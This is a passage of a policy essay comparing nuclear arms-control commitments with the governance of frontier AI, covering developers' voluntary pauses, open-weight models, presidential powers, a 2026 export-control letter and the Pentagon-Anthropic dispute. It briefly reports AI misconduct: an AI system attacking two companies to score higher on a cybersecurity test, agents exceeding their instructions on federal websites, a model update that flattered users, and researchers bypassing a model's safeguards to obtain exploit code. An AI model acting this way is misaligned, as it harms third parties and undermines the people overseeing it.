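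Hoffman considers Gorbachev's role in the programme before May 1990 unclear. Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat who left for the United States in 1992, was harsher. In his memoir *Biohazard* (1999), he wrote that Gorbachev had signed a generous five-year plan for the programme. He also wrote that a decree Gorbachev issued in May 1990 ordered offensive work to end, but that Biopreparat's director had inserted a paragraph keeping the plants ready to resume production. If both stories are true, Gorbachev approved the programme when he was strong and was later too weak to shut it down. Both rest largely on Alibek's memory. But after Zaikov's memo and two conversations with Western leaders, Gorbachev must have known about the programme, and his foreign minister still lied on his behalf, or at least in his name.

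In Putnam's terms, the programme probably began as voluntary defection and may have ended as involuntary defection. The Soviet leaders of the 1970s had so much control over their scientists that no newspaper, court or member of parliament could reveal what they were doing. By 1990 the same secrecy had become a problem for the Soviet leader himself, who depended on the programme's managers to tell him what it was.

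### Promises that outlived the people who made them

In October 1964 Khrushchev's colleagues removed him from office. Dmitry Polyansky, a member of the Presidium, had drafted an indictment that included the Cuban adventure among his failures. Leonid Brezhnev, who succeeded him as party leader, kept the deals with Kennedy, though he could have treated them as part of the same mistake. The Soviet Union went on observing the test ban, and both governments still wanted what the understanding about Cuba gave them. In August 1970 the Soviet chargé d'affaires in Washington asked whether that understanding still stood, and Henry Kissinger, then Nixon's national security adviser, confirmed that it did.

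It is harder to tell whether a looser promise was kept. In April 1964 Khrushchev and President Johnson announced, in parallel statements, that they would cut production of the materials for nuclear weapons. Khrushchev lost power six months later, and no inspector could check whether his successors made the cuts.

George H. W. Bush used the same method on a far larger scale. On 27 September 1991 he announced that the United States would eliminate all its ground-launched tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons and remove all tactical nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines. Gorbachev largely matched him eight days later. These pledges, and those Russian president Boris Yeltsin added in January 1992, are known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives.

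Sokov and Potter's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991-1992* describes the choice as one between speed and durability. Bush acted quickly because the Soviet Union was breaking up and he doubted its government could keep control of thousands of small warheads. He did not ask Congress for approval, and his officials kept even the State Department out until the last moment. He did not have to overrule his generals, since the Joint Chiefs had prepared a package that went further than the one he announced. This is the best case for the claim that a commander can commit a state alone. Bush promised to move and dismantle weapons that his own forces held.

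The weaknesses of these pledges soon became clear. Gorbachev had proposed a binding treaty with verification, but Washington was not ready to negotiate one, and in December the Soviet Union dissolved, and his office with it. The statements gave percentages without starting figures. Both sides had talked of moving some warheads to "central storage". The Americans took this to mean places far from the missile and aircraft bases, while the Russians took it to mean any depot run by the defence ministry's nuclear weapons directorate, even one at a naval base. The United States finished carrying out its pledges in 2003, five years late. In 2004 Russia's foreign ministry declared that the pledges had been a "goodwill" gesture and no longer bound Russia, but in 2018 it described them as "fully relevant".

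A public statement can create a legal duty. In 1974 the International Court of Justice held France to its announcements that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, but only because the court found that France had meant to bind itself.

Sokov and Potter nevertheless credit the initiatives with removing at least 25,000 tactical weapons from service, a deeper cut than any treaty has achieved. They think Russia most likely completed its share two or three years after disowning the promise. The total is rough because neither side published its figures. Russia had its own reasons to get rid of old weapons that were expensive to guard, and these probably explain its cuts better than loyalty to Gorbachev's promise does.

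Unlike the initiatives, the INF Treaty had legal force, exact numbers, inspections and the consent of the Senate. It lasted 31 years and survived the collapse of the Soviet Union. In 2014 the United States formally accused Russia of violating it, and Russia accused the United States in return. President Donald Trump announced in October 2018 that the United States would leave, and the treaty ended on 2 August 2019. Sixteen days later the American military tested a type of ground-launched cruise missile that the treaty had banned.

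The Senate did not vote on the withdrawal. The Constitution requires a two-thirds Senate vote to approve a treaty but has no rule for ending one. When Carter gave notice in 1978 that he was ending a defence treaty with Taiwan, several members of Congress sued him, and the Supreme Court declined to decide the case. Byrd's condition stopped presidents from reinterpreting the INF Treaty without the Senate, but not from leaving it. The United States can therefore leave a treaty more easily than it can join one, and a foreign government that has waited years for a Senate vote may find that the next president can withdraw by written notice alone.

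### Are autocrats better at committing?

One view is that an autocrat is easier to reach agreements with because few people can block him. Gorbachev gave up the Oka in an afternoon, whereas Carter could not get SALT II to a vote. Another view is that an autocrat's promises are less reliable because few people can hold him to them. The economists Douglass North and Barry Weingast made the classic case for this view in *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989), arguing that the English Crown could borrow far more after the revolution of 1688 because Parliament could now stop it from cheating its lenders. Other economic historians have objected that the Crown's interest rates stayed high for decades afterwards, so lenders either were slow to notice the change or were judging the Crown by something else.

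Military alliances offer more cases, but studies of them disagree about whether democracies keep their promises better than other states. Brett Ashley Leeds, in *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (2003), found that democracies were less likely to break their alliance promises in wartime. Erik Gartzke and Kristian Skrede Gleditsch, in *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies* (2004), found the opposite, and suggested that changing majorities make democratic policy unstable. *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments* (2009), by Leeds, Michaela Mattes and Jeremy Vogel, may partly explain the disagreement. It found that states that were not democracies became more likely to abandon an alliance early when a new leader with a different base of support took over, while such changes had little effect on democracies.

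The nuclear record fits neither view neatly. Brezhnev kept Khrushchev's bargains even though he had helped to overthrow Khrushchev. The gravest deception was Soviet, and if the American charge of 2014 is right, the first serious breach of the INF Treaty by a successor state was Russian. But the United States let SALT II lapse and formally ended the INF Treaty. We can't separate the effect of regime type from that of changing interests using a handful of agreements between the same two rivals, and agreements to disarm also differ from alliances.

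Because few people could block Gorbachev, the Americans needed some other reason to believe his promises. He gave them one by accepting inspections. In March 1987 his government proposed inspections at any time and place, which was more than Washington was prepared to accept on its own territory. The final treaty initially allowed each side up to 20 short-notice inspections a year. American inspectors also lived beside a missile plant at Votkinsk, near the Urals, while a Soviet team lived in Utah. Foreign inspectors provided some of the scrutiny that a parliament or a free press might provide in a democracy. The biological weapons ban had no such arrangement, and the West had to wait for a defector to reveal Soviet violations.

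The INF inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty had specified. American intelligence later judged that Russia had probably begun developing a missile that violated the treaty by the mid-2000s. Inspectors might have missed it, since they could visit only listed sites, but after 2001 Russia no longer had to take inspections into account.

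## Who decides when an AI system is trained, released or withdrawn

Under the INF Treaty, inspectors visited factories and bases that the two governments controlled. An agreement on AI would have to cover private companies. Frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the most capable level, make most of the decisions about training, releasing and withdrawing models, and in the United States they seldom need government permission.

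| Step | Who decides | What the developer needs from government in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Funding and chips | Investors, chip suppliers and the developer | Disclosures if it sells shares to the public, and permits for new data centres |
| Training | The developer | Nothing |
| Internal deployment (use inside the company) | The developer | No approval, but California requires regular summaries of risk assessments |
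| External release | The developer | No approval, but California requires a published safety report |
| Access through cloud providers | The developer and the cloud company, by contract | Usually nothing |
| Use by government agencies | The agency | The agency's agreement, for its own use only |
| Withdrawal | The developer, unless it has published the model | Nothing |

The California duties come from SB 53, a 2025 state law. Some developers also let government institutes test a model before release, but only by agreement. China's rules are stricter, as a later section describes.

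### From the first chips to withdrawal

A developer first needs money and computing power. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, raised $81 billion in November 2026 in the largest initial public offering on record, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The Securities and Exchange Commission reviews what such a company tells its investors, not whether its next model is safe to build. The federal government controls chips more tightly, requiring a licence to export the most advanced ones to China, but a developer doesn't need one to buy the same chips for a data centre in Texas.

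Training involves several decisions because it happens in stages. In pretraining, a model learns from an enormous body of text and other data. In later stages, the developer rewards the model for good answers or finished tasks, and can repeat these stages after customers have started using it. Anyone who promises to stop "training" therefore has to specify which stages they mean, since a developer that postpones one stage can use its chips for another.

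Staff at AI companies usually start using a model before customers can, partly to help build its successor. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in autumn 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. It attributed much of the acceleration to AI. An agreement that covered only public releases would not restrict this internal use.

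Many customers reach a model through a cloud provider rather than its developer. Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out computers and sell access to other companies' models, and each can turn away a customer or stop offering a model.

Government agencies, including the armed forces, choose models much as other customers do, though with more security checks. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how defence contractors have partnered with AI companies to build military tools on frontier models. A general can refuse to use such a tool, but that does not stop the developer from selling the underlying model to everyone else.

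A closed model runs only on computers that its developer or the developer's cloud partners control, so the developer can withdraw it by shutting off access. In April 2025 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, withdrew an update to one of its models within days because it had made the model flatter users. No government had to approve the update or its removal.

### Companies that held back on their own

OpenAI held back its own work three times between July and September 2026. It first paused training in July, after its AI system attacked two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). It paused again in late September, hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites. In one case they had taken public information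 from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere. The company promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, 2026). At about the same time, President Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", though OpenAI had just paused training on its own.

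On 28 September OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because its own researchers had raised concerns. The model had become more persistent in finishing tasks, and the company worried about unauthorised behaviour. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) points out that the decision came a day before AI executives were due to meet Trump. Political pressure may therefore have played a part, though nobody is known to have ordered the delay.

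Anthropic's delay came without any such incident. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow how fast they improve their models so that safety work can keep up. On 30 November he announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He wanted time to improve the model's alignment (how well its behaviour fits human intentions) and the security of its weights (the numerical parameters it learns in training). He called the company's steps "voluntary and unilateral".

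*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) lists other measures from the same essay. Anthropic paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, limited internal use of one model pending more tests, and began moving more than 100 technical staff from capability work to safety and security. It will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model for capabilities research. Amodei recommends that legislators require a wait of more than 60 days.

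Each of these decisions resembles a leader's promise not to fire a missile, because the company carries it out by not acting. The company can also end it at any time, and outsiders have little means of checking whether the company is giving anything up. When StanislavKrym (2026) posted the announcement on the forum LessWrong, in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, one reader asked whether Anthropic had finished a round of pretraining and would have spent the time on later stages anyway. Another replied that somebody inside would probably expose a pretence, which is weaker evidence than the bet Schelling's house buyer could show the seller.

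Even a sincere delay by one company may achieve little. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, but the company's rivals did not have to wait. He also said that smaller-scale research would continue and recover some of the lost time, though far from all of it.

Axios described the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma, the game of mutual restraint and cheating that Schelling analysed. This is probably why Amodei also asks for a law, which would bind Anthropic's rivals as its own delay cannot. ABC News quotes his proposal to block training or deployment above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match. The delay did not visibly hurt Anthropic's share price, which rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, although other news may have moved it.

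### Why nobody can recall an open-weight model

A developer can decide whether to publish a model's weights, but it cannot withdraw them afterwards. It can delete the file from its own site but not the copies that other people have downloaded, and nobody has a full list of those people. Anyone with a copy can also retrain the model so that it no longer refuses harmful requests. The developer's filters, monitoring and account bans work only on the copies on its own servers.

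Hatz cites a finding by Girish Sastry and colleagues that the risk of model theft has no direct nuclear parallel. A thief can copy a model many times and leave the original in place, whereas the owner of a stolen warhead can notice that it is missing, and the thief has only one weapon.

Some control remains after a model's weights are published. The largest open-weight models need several expensive chips to run, so a cloud provider can refuse to host one, and a shortage of chips limits how many copies can run at once. But smaller models will run on a good desktop computer.

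Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so the American lead over China gives a rough idea of how far open-weight models lag the best closed ones. ABC News reports that in November 2026 Amodei put that lead at rarely more than six to 12 months. Open-weight models may be somewhat further behind, because Chinese companies do not publish all their models.

Such a short lead limits what an agreement among American developers could achieve. If they had all stopped at the beginning of December 2026 and Chinese developers had carried on at the same pace, a Chinese company would probably have caught up within about a year, on Amodei's figures. If it then published the weights, anyone could have downloaded a model as capable as the best American ones of December 2026. The Chinese developers might have slowed down too, since some of them train on the output of closed models and would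 have had nothing new to learn from. But an American president who wanted to stop the next Chinese open-weight model would have to persuade China's leadership or the company that makes it, because an order to American developers would not apply to that company.

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) expected that light regulation would probably lead to the open release of highly capable models, which they gave as one reason the present arrangement cannot last. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to build the means to halt frontier AI development worldwide.

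### The contrast with nuclear weapons, and a reply

In *The Path to AI Arms Control*, Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison (2023) observed that governments led the development of nuclear technology, whereas private companies are driving AI and are far ahead of any comparable government effort. Kissinger and Allison expected fierce competition to make these companies give national interests too little weight. They also noted that rivals can count missiles but can't easily observe the use of AI, because it is digital, and that AI advances too quickly for the kind of long negotiations that produced nuclear arms control over decades.

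Fujimoto and Benz repeated all three points in 2026. They concluded that AI researchers must take a leading part in arms control, because governments lack the technical methods to verify an agreement.

Kissinger and Allison thought leaders still mattered despite private control of AI. They urged President Joe Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, to meet privately to discuss AI arms control and to explain how each was keeping domestic companies from exporting risks. Their advice assumes that a head of government can answer for companies he does not own. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) makes this assumption explicit by proposing that states hold one another responsible for what their companies do.

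The main reply to the contrast is that private control of AI is less scattered than it sounds. Perhaps ten to twenty companies, most of them American or Chinese, are at or near the frontier, depending on where one draws the line. They share suppliers. Nvidia designs many of the chips they use for training. Google and Amazon design their own, but the Taiwanese company TSMC makes the most advanced chips for all three. TSMC buys its most advanced chip-printing machines from a single Dutch firm, ASML. The Bulletin article compares these finite physical inputs with the materials for a nuclear explosion. Sastry and colleagues, in Hatz's summary, likewise argue that tangible hardware and a concentrated supply chain give governments a form of control that they do not have over data or algorithms.

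This reply is right about the number of companies, but it overstates what a supplier can do. A chip maker can refuse new orders, but it can't take back chips that a developer already owns or control which models run on them. China is also building its own chip industry to escape American export controls. Barnett and Scher noted in 2025 that frontier training required many thousands of advanced chips, but warned that this could change. Control over suppliers would therefore help most with a promise about future growth in computing power, and hardly at all with a promise to withdraw a model already in use.

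### How much the number of decision-makers matters

Suppose a limit on AI holds only if every actor complies, and each complies with probability 0.95, independently of the others. With *n* actors, the limit holds with probability 0.95ⁿ, which falls from 0.95 for one actor to about 0.60 for ten and 0.36 for twenty. For the limit to hold with probability 0.95 with twenty actors, each would have to comply with probability of about 0.997. The 0.95 is invented for illustration, but the probability that the limit holds falls as actors are added for any figure below 1.

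The chance that a promise holds also falls over time, even with only two decision-makers. If two governments each keep a promise with probability 0.95 in any year, and each year is independent of the last, the chance that both keep it for ten years is again about 0.36.

In reality, companies don't decide independently. If twenty companies can break the limit only by buying more chips, and only two suppliers sell them, then only the suppliers' decisions matter, and the limit holds with probability 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90. A regulator might instead have a 0.95 chance of making all twenty companies comply. If it fails, each company decides for itself, and all twenty comply with probability 0.36. The limit then holds with probability 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.36, or about 0.97. A head of government with such a regulator could make a fairly reliable promise on behalf of twenty companies without running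 any of them.

Concentrated authority also makes it more likely that every company breaks the limit at once. If one decision settles what all twenty companies do, there is a 0.05 chance that all of them break it. Twenty companies that decide independently, each with the same 0.05 chance of breaking it, would almost never all do so. Many separate decisions can therefore be safer than one if the limit still works when a few companies break it. For example, if it still works with up to three defectors, the probability that it holds is 0.98 with twenty independent companies, compared with 0.95 with a single decision-maker.

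How well a leader's promise survives refusals therefore depends on the limit promised. A single developer can defeat a ban on publishing the weights of a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, because once the weights are published the model is available everywhere. Castro's refusal alone likewise defeated the inspection of Cuba in 1962. But a rule that developers must test their models or admit outside evaluators keeps most of its value if two companies in twenty refuse, unless those two have the most dangerous models.

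A general slowdown is harder to classify. If one company ignored it, the others would still have gained time for safety work. But that company could take the lead within months, and the others would then have to decide whether to keep waiting. One defection could therefore end the slowdown, because the other companies had agreed to wait only as long as everyone did.

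## What a US president can order AI companies to do

A president who had promised another government a slowdown in AI development would have to stop any US developer that broke away from it. He can dismiss a general who refuses an order, but a company that refuses one can ask a court to decide whether any law gave him the power to issue it.

### Three Supreme Court cases

On 8 April 1952, hours before a national steel strike was due to begin, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. American troops were fighting in Korea, and Truman argued that he could not let the supply of steel for weapons stop. The companies sued, and in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* the Supreme Court ruled against him 6 to 3. Justice Hugo Black wrote that a president's order must rest on an act of Congress or on the Constitution itself,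 and found that Truman's rested on neither. In 1947 Congress had considered letting presidents seize plants during labour disputes and had decided against it. The government gave the mills back, and the steelworkers struck for 53 days.

Later courts have relied less on Black's opinion than on a separate one by Justice Robert Jackson. Under Jackson's approach, a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised his order and weakest when Congress has opposed it. If Congress has said nothing, his power depends on the circumstances.

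No statute authorized Truman's 1952 procedure for ordering atomic strikes either, but the government owned the bombs, so no private owner could sue over it.

In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld an agreement with Iran that the Senate had never voted on. The two countries concluded it on 19 January 1981, Jimmy Carter's last full day in office, and it freed 52 American hostages. In return, the United States promised, among other things, to end lawsuits against Iran in American courts and send the claims to a new tribunal in The Hague. Dames & Moore, an engineering firm, had sued for about $3.4 million that it said Iran owed it for studying the site of a planned nuclear power station. The Court found that a statute on economic emergencies let the president cancel the firm's hold on Iranian assets. No statute expressly let him suspend its lawsuit, but the Court allowed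 it because Congress had long accepted that presidents settle citizens' claims against foreign states in this way. Justice William Rehnquist stressed that the decision was narrow.

The third case concerned José Medellín, a Mexican citizen on death row in Texas. The police had not told him that he could contact his consulate, although a treaty required them to. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled that American courts had to reconsider his case and about 50 others, and President George W. Bush instructed state courts to comply. Texas refused, and it executed Medellín in August 2008, after the Supreme Court had ruled in its favor. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Court accepted that the United States had an international obligation, but held that neither the ruling nor Bush's instruction was law that a Texas court had to follow. Only Congress could turn the obligation into domestic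 law, unless the treaty itself was meant to take effect in American courts.

Suppose a president agrees with China that no American company will train a model above a certain size. After *Medellín*, the agreement alone would probably not bind any company, so the president would need a law that Congress had already passed. His lawyers could cite *Dames & Moore*, but presidents had been settling old claims for well over a century before that case, and they have no comparable history of limiting private research by agreement with a rival.

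### The letter of 12 June 2026

In June 2026 the Trump administration used export control law to stop a model that was already on the market. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable had strong safeguards against misuse and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic and one of its cloud providers, found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

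At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter signed by Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. An is-informed letter is a Commerce Department notice that imposes an export licence requirement on one company immediately, without public rulemaking. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says Anthropic needed a licence to give any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States, access to either model. The law firm HSF Kramer reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply.

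Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone. The company said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it would obey, but it objected to the recall of a product that hundreds of millions of people could use.

The two sides disagree about why this happened, and *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out both accounts. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead official on AI, said the bypass could make the model work as a cyber weapon. He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls only after the company refused. Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too. It later tested this and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026)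 that every model it tried could write the same exploit code, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

Those tests are the company's own, but they are more specific than anything the government has said in public. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision came from the government's evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". According to S&P Global (2026), he would neither confirm nor deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department was fighting Anthropic in court at the time, publicly celebrated the order, which made it harder for outsiders, including foreign governments, to tell whether it was a security decision or part of a feud.

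Commerce lifted the controls in stages. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again and let Anthropic's foreign employees work on it, but left Fable 5 blocked. Anthropic trained a new filter that stopped the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, although it also blocked more harmless coding requests. The company promised to give government testers earlier access to new models, report serious bypasses quickly and set aside computing power for government research. Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and customers could use both models again from 1 July. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a "fragile truce".

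Is-informed letters come closer to release authority than any other power an American president has used on AI. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary export licence applications, but Kessler told the committee that these letters do not need the departments' formal approval. One cabinet member could therefore give an order on a Friday evening that made a product unavailable worldwide the same night.

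The letter probably also influenced companies that never received one. On the day of the second letter, OpenAI said it was releasing its new GPT-5.6 models first to a small group of partners at the government's request, though nobody had ordered it to. When a congressman asked Kessler how the government could get the next developer to come forward voluntarily, he answered that companies now knew the government had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

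### What the letter did not stop

Anthropic's other models stayed online throughout. The company's American employees could still use Fable 5 and Mythos 5 internally and continue training a successor. Its competitors could operate as before, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict models with similar hacking abilities.

The letter also did not bar Americans from either model. They lost access only because Anthropic could not distinguish them from other users. HSF Kramer notes that the company has since changed its privacy policy to allow it to collect users' nationality. If Anthropic can check nationality reliably by the time another such letter arrives, it could cut off foreigners and keep the model running for most people in the United States. A president therefore could not count on another letter to cause a worldwide shutdown.

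Export rules also generally exempt published software and technical information, so a letter of this kind would do little to restrict an open-weight model, even an American one.

Commerce's legal position was uncertain too. The letter cited a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies and a rule against exports that might help the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person in the world. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce had said that using software remotely is not an export if the software stays on its owner's servers. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to bring remote access under export control. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that legislators thought Commerce lacked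 this power. A court that followed Jackson's approach might agree, although the House may only have been trying to remove doubt.

Anthropic negotiated instead of suing, but one of its customers went to court. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an American company with staff in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). Legion said it had built its product on Fable 5 and had a contractual right to use it, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which gave Legion most of what it wanted without a ruling on whether the order was lawful. If a president kept such an order in place for years, many more customers would have a reason to sue.

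### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Hegseth's dispute with Anthropic tested whether the government could make a company loosen its own limits. The Pentagon had used Claude since 2024 under a contract that prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 it asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

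The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a meeting on 24 February 2026 at which Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. He said that if it refused, he would declare it a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from government work, or he might instead declare it essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, President Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.

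The Pentagon issued its formal designation under two statutes, one of which can be challenged only in the federal appeals court in Washington. A&O Shearman's *DoW and Anthropic showdown continues* explains that Anthropic therefore had to sue in two courts, which reached opposite results.

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had punished the company for criticising it, had given it no chance to respond first, and had no real evidence that it might sabotage its own model. The day after the Pentagon completed the designation, the official who had written its justification emailed Anthropic to say the two sides were "very close" to a new contract. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, objected that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty an army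 faces when its supplier keeps control over lawful military uses.

The appeals court in Washington sided with the Pentagon on 25 September, by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude so that it would not perform some national security tasks. The Pentagon can therefore go on removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive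 Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

Even Lin left the Pentagon free to choose its suppliers. She also rejected an argument based on *Youngstown*, because Anthropic had not shown that Trump clearly lacked the power to tell federal agencies to stop using a product. A president has much stronger legal authority to tell his own agencies what to buy and use than to tell a company what to make. So he could promise another government a good deal about how the American military will use AI, and expect the armed forces to obey.

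The president has less power over the companies. The Pentagon's measures put several billion dollars of Anthropic's 2026 revenue at risk, by the company's estimate, and it still refused the ultimatum. A developer that depended more heavily on government contracts might have given in.

### The Defense Production Act

Hegseth's other threat relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the government direct private industry for national defence. When Truman seized the steel mills, the Act also included a power to requisition property, but his government admitted that it had not met the conditions for using it. Congress let that power lapse in 1953. The powers that matter most for AI are these:

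| Power | What it allows | Possible use on AI | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority orders | The government can make a company accept a defence order and fill it before others | Making a developer run a model for the armed forces | A supplier may reject an order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who won't accept its usual terms |
| Allocation | The government can direct where materials, services and facilities go | Reserving chips or data centres for defence work | To control the general market for a material, the president must find that it is scarce and essential to defence |
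| Information-gathering | The government can demand reports and records | Finding out who is training large models | It stops nobody from training |
| Voluntary agreements | Competitors can cooperate under government supervision, with a defence against antitrust claims | Letting developers agree on a joint pause | No company has to join |

Presidents have used the Act in emergencies. In March 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, Trump used it to order General Motors to make ventilators. The next month his administration used the allocation power to keep scarce masks and gloves from leaving the country. In October 2023, Joe Biden used the Act to order companies to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and to share their safety test results. Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

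Hegseth never carried out his threat, so no court had to decide whether a priority order could remove Claude's limits. Anthropic would probably have argued that it did not sell a Claude without them, and that they were among its usual terms. The Pentagon could have answered that it already had the model and was asking only for a different contract. As Lin observed, the threat also contradicted the other threat, since a company can hardly be both essential to national security and a danger to it.

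A president's power to use the Act to prevent training is even less certain. The allocation power covers "services, and facilities" as well as materials and lets the president set conditions, so he might order that data centres above a certain size do only approved work. But Congress passed the Act to help the government obtain things it needs for defence, and a ban on training would not do that. The Supreme Court has also become reluctant to read sweeping economic powers into old or general laws. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), it required clear authorisation from Congress before a regulator could push the country's power stations away from coal.

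The Act is a weak basis for a long-term promise because Congress extends most of it for only a few years at a time. One extension ran to 30 September 2026, and a president would need another to issue priority orders or allocate computing power after that date. The section on voluntary agreements has no expiry date. It might be the most useful part for a slowdown, because companies that agree among themselves to hold back a product could otherwise face antitrust suits.

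### Voluntary promises to the White House

Trump has mostly asked AI companies for promises instead of giving them orders. On 2 June 2026, ten days before the letter to Anthropic, he signed an executive order that encourages developers to give the government access to advanced models 30 days before release. The period was 90 days in earlier drafts, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The order expressly created no licensing requirement.

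On 29 September, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that the companies promised internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the terms as "police yourselves". Kanchwala (2026), in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, notes that the Accord creates no legally binding rules. Trump called it "morally binding". In practice, a company that breaks the Accord may be embarrassed and may anger a president who has shown that he can hurt the company.

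The Accord became more concrete in December. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reported that the six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. If the companies meet these deadlines, the government should know more about what they are doing, but none of these steps limits what they may train or release. Amazon and Microsoft, which also train models, are not among the six.

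Another government would find it hard to rely on such arrangements, partly because it can't see all of them. China's leaders have little reason to make concessions in return for unpublished rules, such as the administration's framework for reviewing frontier models. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged the administration to publish that framework so that Congress could use it in writing a law.

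### One release, or a limit that lasts for years

Export controls would give a president little to offer China. The Commerce Department designed them to keep American technology away from foreigners. If it blocked foreign access to a new model, Chinese users would lose the model while American developers kept improving it. China's leaders would more likely want the United States to limit its own training, but an is-informed letter does not restrict training.

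If Trump promised in December 2026 that no American company would train a model with more than a set amount of computing power for five years, the promise would run until December 2031, almost three years after his term ends in January 2029. He might get the largest companies to agree, and he could threaten the others with export controls or the loss of contracts. But he has no clear legal power to forbid the training itself, and a new company with enough money and chips could ignore the agreement because it had never signed it. His successor could also drop the policy in a day, as Trump did with Biden's reporting order and with a rule from Biden's last week in office that put the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control.

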